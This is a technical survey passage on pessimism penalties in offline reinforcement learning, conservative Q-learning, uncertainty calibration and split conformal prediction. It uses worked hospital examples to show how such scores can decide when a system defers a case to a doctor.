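But the approval applies only to the average outcome. If B improves recovery by ten points for 90% of patients and reduces it by 20 points for the other 10%, the policy gains seven points overall and still passes. Bounds for each patient type could reveal this harm, provided that the types separate the two groups and each type has enough support.

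## Pessimism penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Finite-sample bounds test a treatment or policy that someone has already proposed. Offline reinforcement learning also has to find the policy, which covers a sequence of decisions, using only a log of past decisions. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value in each situation favours actions that appear in the log only once or twice and happened to turn out well.

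Suppose the hospital has 400 records of treatment A, with a recovery rate of 70%, and one record for each of ten other drugs, each with a true recovery rate of 50%. The chance that at least one of those ten patients recovered is 1,023 in 1,024. That patient's drug then has an observed recovery rate of 100%, so a system that picks the highest observed rate will give it to everyone, however many records of A there are. As a result, 20 fewer of every 100 patients will recover than if they had received A.

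A pessimism penalty prevents this by lowering each estimate, with larger reductions where there is less supporting data. Researchers designed these penalties for choosing between actions, so using them to decide when to defer takes some care.

### Three sources of loss

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss of a learned policy, meaning the value it gives up compared with the best possible policy, into three parts. For a single decision, let $\mu(a)$ be the true average reward of action $a$, $\hat\mu(a)$ its estimate, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the action that the system chooses. Then

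$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(\hat a)=\underbrace{\hat\mu(\hat a)-\mu(\hat a)}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\mu(a^*)-\hat\mu(a^*)}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\hat\mu(a^*)-\hat\mu(\hat a)}_{\text{optimisation error}} .$$

Spurious correlation is the amount by which the system overestimates the action it chose, and intrinsic uncertainty is the amount by which it underestimates the best action. Optimisation error is never positive if the system chooses the action with the highest estimate. In the example, spurious correlation is 50 points, intrinsic uncertainty is 0 and optimisation error is −30, which add up to the loss of 20.

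Of the first two parts, intrinsic uncertainty averages out to zero over many datasets, because each estimate is right on average and the best action doesn't depend on the data. The other part doesn't, because the system chooses $\hat a$ using the same data that contain the errors, so it tends to choose an action whose error is large and positive. In Jin and colleagues' illustration, rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1, so an average over $N(a)$ records has variance $1/N(a)$. If ten actions are all worth exactly zero and have one record each, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average.

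The same split holds for sequences of decisions, with each part summed over the steps. Spurious correlation is harder to avoid in this setting because a log rarely contains many records of every action in every state.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues' remedy, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step $h$, it does the following:

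1. For every state $s$ and action $a$, estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, using the values already computed for step $h+1$. (After the last step, the value is zero.)
2. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. Truncate the result, raising it to 0 if it is negative and lowering it to $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining steps could earn, if it is higher.
4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state.
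5. Pass that result back as the value of the state, for use at step $h-1$.

With $\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1}$ for the estimate in the first operation, the score of an action is

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\big\{(\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a),\;H-h+1\big\}^+ .$$

Algorithms that can try actions out often add a similar term instead of subtracting it, so that they explore what they know little about. Jiang and Xie describe this optimism as the opposite of pessimism, because it leads a learner away from the data it has instead of keeping it close to that data.

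The penalty has to be large enough. Jin and colleagues call $\Gamma$ a $\xi$-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the collection of the data,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)\quad\text{for all }s,a,h .$$

Here $\mathbb B_h$ is the Bellman operator for the true rewards and transition probabilities. The failure probability $\xi$ covers all states, actions and steps together because the policy could come to rely on a single action whose penalty is too small.

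If $\Gamma$ meets this condition, then with probability at least $1-\xi$

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would go through. The reason is easiest to see for a single decision. With the penalised estimates in place of $\hat\mu$, the system never overestimates the action it chose, so spurious correlation adds nothing to the loss. Optimisation error adds nothing either. That leaves the underestimate of the best action, whose estimate may be too low by $\Gamma(a^*)$ through chance and by another $\Gamma(a^*)$ through the penalty.

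The bound doesn't include the penalties of bad actions, so it doesn't matter how rarely those actions appear in the log. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the assumptions researchers make about support. The strongest requires the logging policy to have some chance of taking every action in every reachable state. The weakest, which is enough for pessimism, requires this only for the actions that one best policy takes in the states it reaches. Jiang and Xie point out that even if the log doesn't meet the weakest assumption, a pessimistic algorithm can still compete with any policy that the log supports well.

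The learned policy can also beat the people who produced the log. If doctors usually chose a poor treatment but chose a good one often enough to support it, the system can switch to the good one. (The theorem also allows for some dependence between records, under a condition on how the data arose.)

### Penalties from features and from counts

Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$. The algorithm estimates values by ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a small pull towards zero. The penalty is

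$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=\sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $K$ is the number of trajectories and $\lambda=1$. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ records how much data the log has in each direction of the feature space. If 99 records have the features (1, 0) and three have (0, 1), $\Lambda$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is then $\beta/10$ for another case like the 99 and $\beta/2$ for one like the three. A case with features (0.6, 0.8), which the log has never contained, gets a penalty of about $0.40\beta$, because both ingredients have appeared separately. This is useful if values really are linear in the features, and misleading if the combination has an effect of its own.

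Jin and colleagues also interpret the penalty in Bayesian terms. In a regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the square root in the penalty is the standard deviation of the prediction given the data. When this standard deviation is small, its square is about twice the information that one more record of this kind would provide. The square root therefore measures epistemic uncertainty.

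If every state-action pair has its own feature, the problem becomes a table and $\Lambda_h$ simply counts records. The penalty reduces to

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}},$$

where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of records of that pair at step $h$. The ridge regression also divides by $N+1$ instead of $N$, so it estimates B's recovery rate as 17/21, or 81%, and A's as just under 70%. With $\beta=1$, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the choice between treatments looks like this:

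| Treatment | Records | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.698 | 0.050 | 0.648 |
| B | 20 | 0.810 | 0.218 | 0.591 |
| A drug that worked once | 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0 |

The system keeps A. The theorem's formula gives a maximum loss of 10 points if A is the best treatment and 44 points if B is, although keeping A would lose only 15 points if the observed rates were the true ones.

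The proof requires a much larger $\beta$, $c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\xi)}$, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. For 1,000 types of patient and two treatments, with 420 records per type and $\xi=0.05$, this is nearly $10{,}000c$. For this one-step table, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound would need a multiplier of only about 2.4. The linear formula is so much larger partly because it also has to work for sequences, where the values of later steps are estimated from the same records, so the proof must hold for every value function that the algorithm might produce. Using separate trajectories for each step lowers the factor $d$ to about $\sqrt d$. In practice people tune $\beta$, and a tuned penalty still ranks decisions by support but no longer has a known failure probability.

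The penalty has the right form in a worst-case sense. Jin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which its loss is, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the sum in the bound, leaving out $\beta$. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) applies the linear penalty to learning from few human-supplied reward labels. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that subtracts a Hoeffding-style penalty at each update of Q-learning, which estimates values without modelling how states follow one another.

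Other penalties take the variance into account, as the empirical Bernstein bound does. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), the penalty for a table of states is

$$b_h(s,a)=\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ell\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{h+1})}{N_h(s,a)}}+\frac{cH\ell}{N_h(s,a)},\;H\right\},$$

where $\ell$ is a logarithmic factor and the variance is that of the next state's estimated value. An action with predictable consequences gets a smaller penalty than one with variable consequences and the same number of records. This can have a strange side effect. If one possible next state becomes more valuable, the variance rises too, and the penalty may grow by more than the estimate. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) shows that adding the two terms can therefore give a next state's value a negative weight, and avoids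 this by using the second kind of term as a floor for the penalty.

### Using the penalty as an alarm

Pessimistic value iteration has no option to defer, so it must choose an action even in a state that never appears in the log. With a table of counts, every action in such a state has an estimate of zero before the penalty. Truncation then makes all the values equal, and the choice is arbitrary. With shared features, records of other states may leave some actions with a positive value, and the system picks the highest. A designer who wants a person to handle such states has to add an alarm, and could base it on either the penalty at the current decision or the pessimistic value.

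The local penalty, $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, measures how little the log contains about action $a$ in state $s$. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends a similar check before anyone uses a learned policy. It suggests estimating support with, for example, ridge leverage scores (the quantity under the square root in the linear penalty). If support is poor, it suggests holding back the policy until more data arrive.

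The pessimistic value also includes the penalties from all later steps. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can lead an algorithm to reject a well-supported action. In the paper's example, the first decision has three options. One leads to a "forest" of many rarely visited states with good outcomes, another to a forest with bad outcomes, and the third to a safe but mediocre path that the logging policy usually took. The log contains enough trajectories through the good forest to show that it is the best choice. But each state in that forest has few records, so a pessimistic algorithm penalises them all and stays on the mediocre path. If the designer makes the algorithm less demanding, it may enter the bad forest instead. In the paper's simulations, one such algorithm's average result in the worst 5% of cases remained poor even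 with fairly large datasets.

Suppose 800 hospital patients received a drug, all reached the same condition afterwards, and 560 recovered. Another 200 had an operation and ended up in 20 different conditions, with ten patients in each, and nine of the ten in each condition recovered. Doctors gave all the patients the same follow-up treatment. With $\beta=1$, the penalty for the follow-up is 0.035 after the drug and 0.30 after the operation. Carrying the values back to the first decision gives the drug a pessimistic value of 0.63 and the operation 0.44, so the system chooses the drug.

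But 180 of the 200 patients who had the operation recovered. Hoeffding's 95% lower bound on the recovery rate from operating and then following up as the doctors did is 0.81, well above the drug's upper bound of 0.74. The log therefore supports the operation, even though it has little data on each condition that may follow.

An alarm based on the local penalty handles this case better. The operation's own penalty is only 0.07, so an alarm set at 0.2 would let the system recommend it. The follow-up has a penalty of 0.30, so the system would hand it over to the doctors, whose results after the operation are already in the log. Pessimistic value iteration doesn't account for this handover, because it computes values as if the system will make every later decision itself. Sharma and colleagues build an algorithm around returning such states to the logging policy.

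A pessimistic policy tends to choose well-supported actions, so an alarm that checks only the chosen action's local penalty will rarely go off. In the choice between A and B, the system picks A, which has a penalty of 0.05, and raises no alarm, although B has the higher estimate and might be much better. To catch such cases, the alarm would also have to check whether a rejected action could plausibly beat the chosen one. Whether to defer then depends on what the doctor knows about B.

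A low pessimistic value is also ambiguous because it can mean that an action is dangerous or that there is too little data on it. Suppose 255 of 899 patients recovered under one treatment, and all three patients recovered under another. With $\beta=1$, the first has an estimate of 0.283 and a penalty of 0.033, and the second has an estimate of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.5. Both have a pessimistic value of 0.25. A system that is only choosing a treatment can avoid both. The difference matters for deferral because the first treatment is known to be poor, while a doctor might have experience with the second, or the hospital might want to collect more records of it.

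A system can tell whether a low penalized value comes from low expected reward or high uncertainty if it stores the reward and penalty terms separately. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) separates the expected sum of rewards from the expected sum of uncertainty penalties. A high expected sum of penalties indicates that the plan passes through states the training data covers poorly, even if the penalty at the first step is small.

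### Ensembles and learned models

Neural networks have no matrix $\Lambda$ that counts their data, so researchers replace the linear penalty with one they hope behaves similarly. They usually use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different starting points or different resamples of the data. The networks should agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train several Q-functions, which each estimate the value of taking a given action and then following the policy. They use the standard deviation of these estimates as the penalty. In a small demonstration, they train ten networks on 60 points in a plane, and the disagreement between the networks rises smoothly with distance from the points. They also show that in linear problems the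 standard deviation, suitably scaled, estimates the linear penalty.

With neural networks, however, subtracting the penalty during training on the logged actions was not enough. The network could still give extremely high values to actions outside the log, and the pull towards zero that limits these values in a linear model didn't prevent it. Bai and colleagues therefore also train the network on actions that the current policy would choose in logged states. The outcomes of those actions are unknown, so the training target is the network's own estimate minus a penalty. They start with a strong penalty and weaken it as the estimates improve.

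Researchers who subtract a multiple of the spread from an average have estimated that spread from quite different amounts of information. Chatterjee (2026), in *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)*, uses the mean and standard deviation of a Bayesian posterior and also penalises departures from the logging policy. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its lower bound from two Q-functions, because many algorithms already keep two. The standard deviation of two numbers is half their difference, so the penalty is zero when both Q-functions make the same mistake.

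Another family of methods learns a model of how states follow from actions and trains the policy inside that model. The policy may then exploit errors in the model, so these methods penalise rewards where the model is uncertain. *MOPO* (2020) trains an ensemble of models, each of which predicts a bell curve for the next state and reward. It replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\max_{i}\lVert\Sigma^i(s,a)\rVert_F ,$$

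where $\Sigma^i$ is the spread that model $i$ predicts and $\lambda$ is a weight that the user tunes.

Sources disagree about what such a penalty measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic, that is, disagreement between models because of limited data. *MOPO* itself aims to capture chance as well. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the variance of an ensemble blends the two. For $M$ models with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the total variance is

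$$\frac1M\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 ,$$

where the first term is the average predicted chance and the second the disagreement between models.

The distinction affects which cases go to the doctor. Suppose every model predicts the same average blood pressure after one drug, with a spread of 15 points because patients' reactions vary. For a second drug, each model predicts a spread of 3 points, but their averages range from 100 to 140. The second drug's average effect is far more uncertain, yet *MOPO*'s formula gives the first drug the larger penalty. An alarm based on that penalty would send the doctor cases whose outcome is mostly chance. An alarm meant to detect missing knowledge should use the disagreement term.

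*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes ensemble penalties as heuristics that stand in for an upper bound on the model's error. The theorem about twice the penalty applies only if they really are upper bounds, which needs testing on data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a multiple of its uncertainty score bounds the error, but only near the data. Elsewhere it uses the maximum possible value as the penalty, which no error can exceed. MOReL, another model-based method, makes a similar division. According to Chatterjee, it sends simulated trajectories that leave the data to an absorbing "unknown" state. This comes closest to an alarm because it explicitly separates known from unknown.

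Model-based penalties have produced usable policies, including policies for real robots in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). But the chemotherapy study reports that *MOPO* often can't match expert performance, even when the log contains expert decisions. A penalty that is badly scaled, or large for the wrong states or actions, can stop a policy from taking good actions as well as bad ones.

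### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, is pessimistic without computing any uncertainty. It fits a Q-function to the data as usual but adds a term to the training objective,

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{s,a\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big),$$

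which lowers the values of actions that the learned policy $\pi$ favours and raises those of actions in the log $\mathcal D$. The addition takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and on many benchmark tasks the method scored two to five times higher than earlier ones.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's value under this Q-function is a lower bound on its true value. However, the size of the reduction depends on how much the policy differs from the logging policy, and not on how many records there are. For a single decision, it equals $\alpha$ times

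$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\hat\pi_b$ is the share of each action in the log. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this sum as a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence. Giving everyone treatment B, with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, shows how it differs from a penalty based on counts:

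| Records of A | Records of B | Reduction in conservative Q-learning | Penalty from counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.218 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.071 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.071 |

Ten times as much data of the same kind does not change the reduction. The proof allows a smaller $\alpha$ as the data grow, but the user has to lower it. B has the same support in the third row as in the second, but its reduction is ten times smaller because doctors chose B more often relative to A.

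The bound also doesn't hold for each action separately. In the first row, the learned value of B is 0.65, but the extra term raises A's value to 0.71, above its observed rate of 0.70. A system that compared A's learned value with a doctor's results would be using a slight overestimate. Kumar and colleagues accept this because bounding every action would make the estimates lower than necessary, and learning a policy requires only the policy's average value, but deferral decisions often concern one action in one state.

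The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes conservative Q-learning as having a similar effect to an uncertainty penalty, but "without explicit uncertainty estimation". Sharma and colleagues give an example where the lack of an explicit estimate causes trouble. The logging policy usually takes a mediocre action out of ten available. Of the other nine, one is the best and eight are disastrous, but the disastrous ones are hard to detect from the data. With a strong penalty, conservative Q-learning stays with the mediocre action, and with a weak one it picks a disastrous action. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) adds a separate uncertainty score to the method so that the amount of conservatism can vary with the uncertainty.

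### Rewards learned from people's preferences

In some logs, the reward itself is an estimate. Developers of language models, for example, often ask people which of two answers to a prompt they prefer, fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the language model to produce answers with high estimated reward. An answer may then have the highest estimated reward only because the reward model was fitted to few similar answers, just as a drug that was tried once and worked may look better than it is.

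Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear, $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, and that people prefer answer $a_1$ to $a_0$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(s,a_1)}}{e^{r(s,a_0)}+e^{r(s,a_1)}} .$$

Zhu and colleagues first find the $\theta$ that makes the observed choices most likely. They then form a confidence set, which contains the true $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and score each policy by its lowest value under any $\theta$ in the set. This value is the estimate minus a penalty of the same form as in linear pessimistic value iteration. They construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the estimated value loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt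 n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Suppose one answer has the features (1, 1) and another (1, 0), and people compare only these two. The data contain information about the second feature but none about the first, because it has the same value in both answers. A penalty on either answer's total reward could then be arbitrarily large, even if the data are sufficient to predict accurately which answer people prefer. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector, such as the features of the most common answer in the data, from each answer's features. The penalty then measures uncertainty about how much better or worse an answer is than the reference. For deferral, the natural reference would be the answer a person would give if the system deferred.

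Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, work with even less information, a log of what a person did in each state with no rewards or comparisons. They assume that the person chooses better actions more often, according to a specific formula, and use the choices to estimate how much the person values each action and then the rewards. They then run pessimistic value iteration with a penalty that also covers the error in the estimated rewards. The method depends on an accurate model of the person, since a habit unrelated to the outcome would look like a preference.

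People may also have different preferences. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give the example of a model that learns from college students' comparisons and then answers questions from preschool children. Their reward depends on features of both the person and the answer, which requires a parameter for every pair of features. To reduce the number of parameters, they assume that a few underlying factors explain most of the interaction. With 20 features for the person, 4,096 for the answer and three factors, the parameter count that determines their bound falls from about 82,000 to about 12,000. Their pessimistic policy had smaller losses than existing methods in simulations and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of varied preferences.

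Reward models are usually neural networks, and Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with them. Developers instead often penalise the language model for moving away from its original version, which Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying. The penalty keeps the model near answers that the data support, but like conservative Q-learning, it does not estimate how wrong the reward for a particular answer may be.

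## What it takes for an uncertainty score to be calibrated

An uncertainty score can be good in four ways, and different uses depend on different ones. For example, a pessimism penalty with a hand-tuned weight may be adequate for choosing between two treatments but useless for comparing a treatment with a doctor's results, because nobody knows how often the true error exceeds the penalty.

### Four properties

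A score is valid if it is never smaller than the true error, and tight if it is close to the true error. It is correctly ordered if it is larger for cases with larger errors. It is calibrated if its stated error rates match the rates that occur, so that a system is wrong on 20% of the cases to which it gives an error rate of 20%. (A score computed from data can be valid only with a stated probability, like the lower confidence bounds.)

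Each property can hold without the other three. Suppose that four types of patient are equally common, and that a system misdiagnoses 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% of them. The table shows four scores for the system's error rate, each with one property only:

| Score | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Valid only | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
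| Tight only | 9% | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| Correctly ordered only | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Calibrated only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The valid score is always high enough but ranks the types in reverse order. The tight score is never off by more than four points, but it is too low for three of the types and ranks the first two in the wrong order. The calibrated score gives every patient the overall average, which is correct for the patients as a whole but far too low for type 4, and it does not distinguish between the types.

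Real scores can come close to this last case. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had eleven small language models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer as a number up to 100. The smallest model got 34% of the science questions right, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average. A standard correction, fitted on 200 other questions, reduced this gap to about two points, but the corrected confidence still hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model's AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 means a random order and 1 a perfect one.

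### Uses that need order and uses that need scale

If a threshold is fitted on held-out cases, the scores only have to rank the cases correctly. Suppose the hospital has old cases with known diagnoses that weren't used in training. It can sort them by score and look for a cut-off that keeps the error rate below 8% among the cases at or under it. With the correctly ordered score in the table, keeping patients who score 2% or less gives an actual error rate of 7.5%. The scores are much too low, but this doesn't affect the result because the hospital calculates the error rate from the diagnoses.

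For the same reason, recalibrating a score does not improve such a threshold. Shen proves that any strictly increasing correction leaves the possible combinations of error rate and deferral rate unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers that may abstain, except that temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher confidence when there are more than two classes. This popular correction divides a classifier's raw scores for all the classes by a constant before turning them into probabilities.

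The benefit of deferring the least confident cases also depends on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested nine fast decision models on 600 questions about which command to give in the video game Doom, and counted an answer as right if it matched a rule-based labeller. Deferred questions went to a slower reasoning model, not a person. Laya was right 56% of the time with an AUROC of 0.89, and Kev 9B was right 60% of the time with an AUROC of 0.61. Deferring the least confident 30% of decisions raised Laya's accuracy to 75%, which was 15 points better than deferring a random 30%. Kev 9B reached only 62%, no better than with random deferral. Across the nine models, each tested with the answer options in two different orders, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain over random deferral was 0.87. Calibration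 was a poor guide to AUROC, since the two best-calibrated models ranked in the middle.

Laya's high AUROC came almost entirely from differences between kinds of situation. Its confidence was high for fights and doors, which it usually got right, and low for exits and items to collect, which it usually got wrong. Within a single kind of situation, its AUROC was 0.52. A medical score like this would send every patient with a rare disease to the doctor, which may be a good policy, but it could not be used to predict which of two patients with the same disease the system was about to misdiagnose. The ranking also depended partly on the fixed order of the options. When Bailo shuffled them, Laya's overall AUROC fell to 0.72 and its gain over random deferral fell to seven points.

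A rule that compares the score with a doctor's record needs a score on the correct scale. Suppose that handing over a patient has an expected loss of 12%, counting the doctor's own errors and a penalty for asking. The best rule is then to keep types 1 and 2 and hand over types 3 and 4, for an average loss of 9.75%. If the system compares the scores in the table directly with 12%, the tight score leads to this rule, although it is neither valid nor correctly ordered. The valid score and the calibrated score are above 12% for everyone, so the system hands over every patient, for an average loss of 12%. The correctly ordered score is below 12% for everyone, so the system keeps every patient, for an average loss of 20%.

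A valid uncertainty score never leads the system to keep a patient it should have handed over, which is why finite-sample bounds are attractive. But if the score is also loose, the system may hand over every patient. The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration also requires a valid penalty, and a tighter penalty lowers the guaranteed bound on the loss.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out what a wrong scale costs when a small language model can hand a question to a larger one. Just before giving its answer, the small model should hand over if its probability of being right is below

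$$q-\frac{\gamma}{L},$$

where $q$ is the larger model's accuracy, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over and $L$ the cost of a wrong answer. With the values in Shaikh's simulation, 0.9, 0.15 and 1, the threshold is 0.75. Nobody fits this threshold to past cases, since it follows from the costs alone, so an error in the probability goes straight into the decision. If the true probability is 0.6 and the system's estimate is 0.8, the small model answers at an expected cost of 0.40 when handing over would have cost 0.25. Shaikh proves that the average loss from such mistakes is at most $L$ times the average error in the probabilities.

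A small average calibration error doesn't rule out large losses, as the score of 20% for everyone shows. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It also rises when a score ignores information that would separate the cases. In the table, the true error rates have a Brier score of 0.136, and the uniform 20% has 0.160. Any rule of this kind has the most difficulty when the model is confident and wrong. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the small model's failures look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of questions the system handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

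### How well ensemble penalties track real errors

Penalties based on ensembles of learned models have not been proven valid, so researchers have to test them against real errors. Lu, Ball and colleagues made an early comparison in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They trained ensembles to predict the next state and measured how closely several penalties followed the actual prediction error.

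They used two kinds of test data. The first was logs from the same robot under other policies. The second came from policies that they had trained inside the learned model without any penalty, choosing those whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They replayed these policies' actions in the true simulator to see where the model had gone wrong. This is the harder test and the more relevant one, because learned policies tend to exploit the model's mistakes. Each cell gives the rank correlation, which depends only on order, followed by the linear correlation:

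| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (*MOPO*) | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Largest gap between two models | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
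| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 / 0.11 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

The first three penalties order errors fairly well, though clearly less well for HalfCheetah once a policy exploits the model. The fourth, which researchers designed for learning with far less data, is close to useless here. Lu and colleagues also found that changing the number of models in an ensemble could improve rank correlation while reducing linear correlation.

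Neither correlation tests validity or scale. A penalty that was always a tenth of the true error would have a correlation of 1 on both measures. In practice, the scale comes from the weight $\lambda$ on the penalty. When Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on twelve datasets, the chosen weight for the ensemble standard deviation ranged from about 1 to 37. A penalty of a given size therefore means something different in each task, so a threshold or comparison that works in one task will not carry over to another.

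Lu and colleagues also tried the penalties as alarms for unusually large errors. For the largest 10% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 and an average precision of 0.55, meaning that a little over half of the alarms were correct when averaged over thresholds. For the largest 1%, the AUROC rose to 0.93 but the average precision fell to 0.25. When large errors are rare, even a penalty that ranks errors well will raise mostly false alarms, and a doctor would have to handle all of them. The penalties were worse at detecting distance from the logged data, with an AUROC of 0.79 for the furthest 10% of cases. Lu and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a fault, because a learned model can be accurate at some distance from its data.

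### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a score the correct scale by using errors on held-out cases. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, sets out the "split" version and its guarantee. For a hospital that wants to predict how many days a patient will stay, it works like this:

1. Divide the records at random into a training part and a calibration part with $n$ patients.
2. Fit a predictor on the training part, by any method.
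3. For each calibration patient, compute the error $\alpha_i$, the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual stay.
4. Sort the errors and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, as $\hat q$.
5. For a new patient, give the interval from $\hat q$ days below the prediction to $\hat q$ days above it.

With 99 calibration patients and $\delta=0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest error. If that is six days, every new patient gets an interval of six days either side of the prediction. A new patient's interval contains the actual stay with probability at least $1-\delta$, here 90%. If no two errors are equal, the probability exceeds $1-\delta$ by at most $1/(n+1)$, here one percentage point. The lower bound holds because, if the new patient is no different from the 99 others, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in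 the combined ranking, and it is at most $\hat q$ in 90 of them. The guarantee holds for any error distribution and even for a poor predictor, though a poor predictor will have wide intervals. A finite interval requires at least nine calibration patients at this $\delta$, because with eight $\hat q$ would have to be the ninth smallest error, which does not exist.

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as patients, so with one particular set of 99, the true coverage could easily be 87% or 93%. Each interval also predicts an individual patient's outcome, so it may be wide only because outcomes vary by chance, and width alone is not a good reason to call a doctor.

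The counting argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Independent and identically distributed records meet this condition, but independence is not required. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, even though each draw affects the next. The condition fails if the new patient comes from a different population, or if doctors have changed their practice since the log ended.

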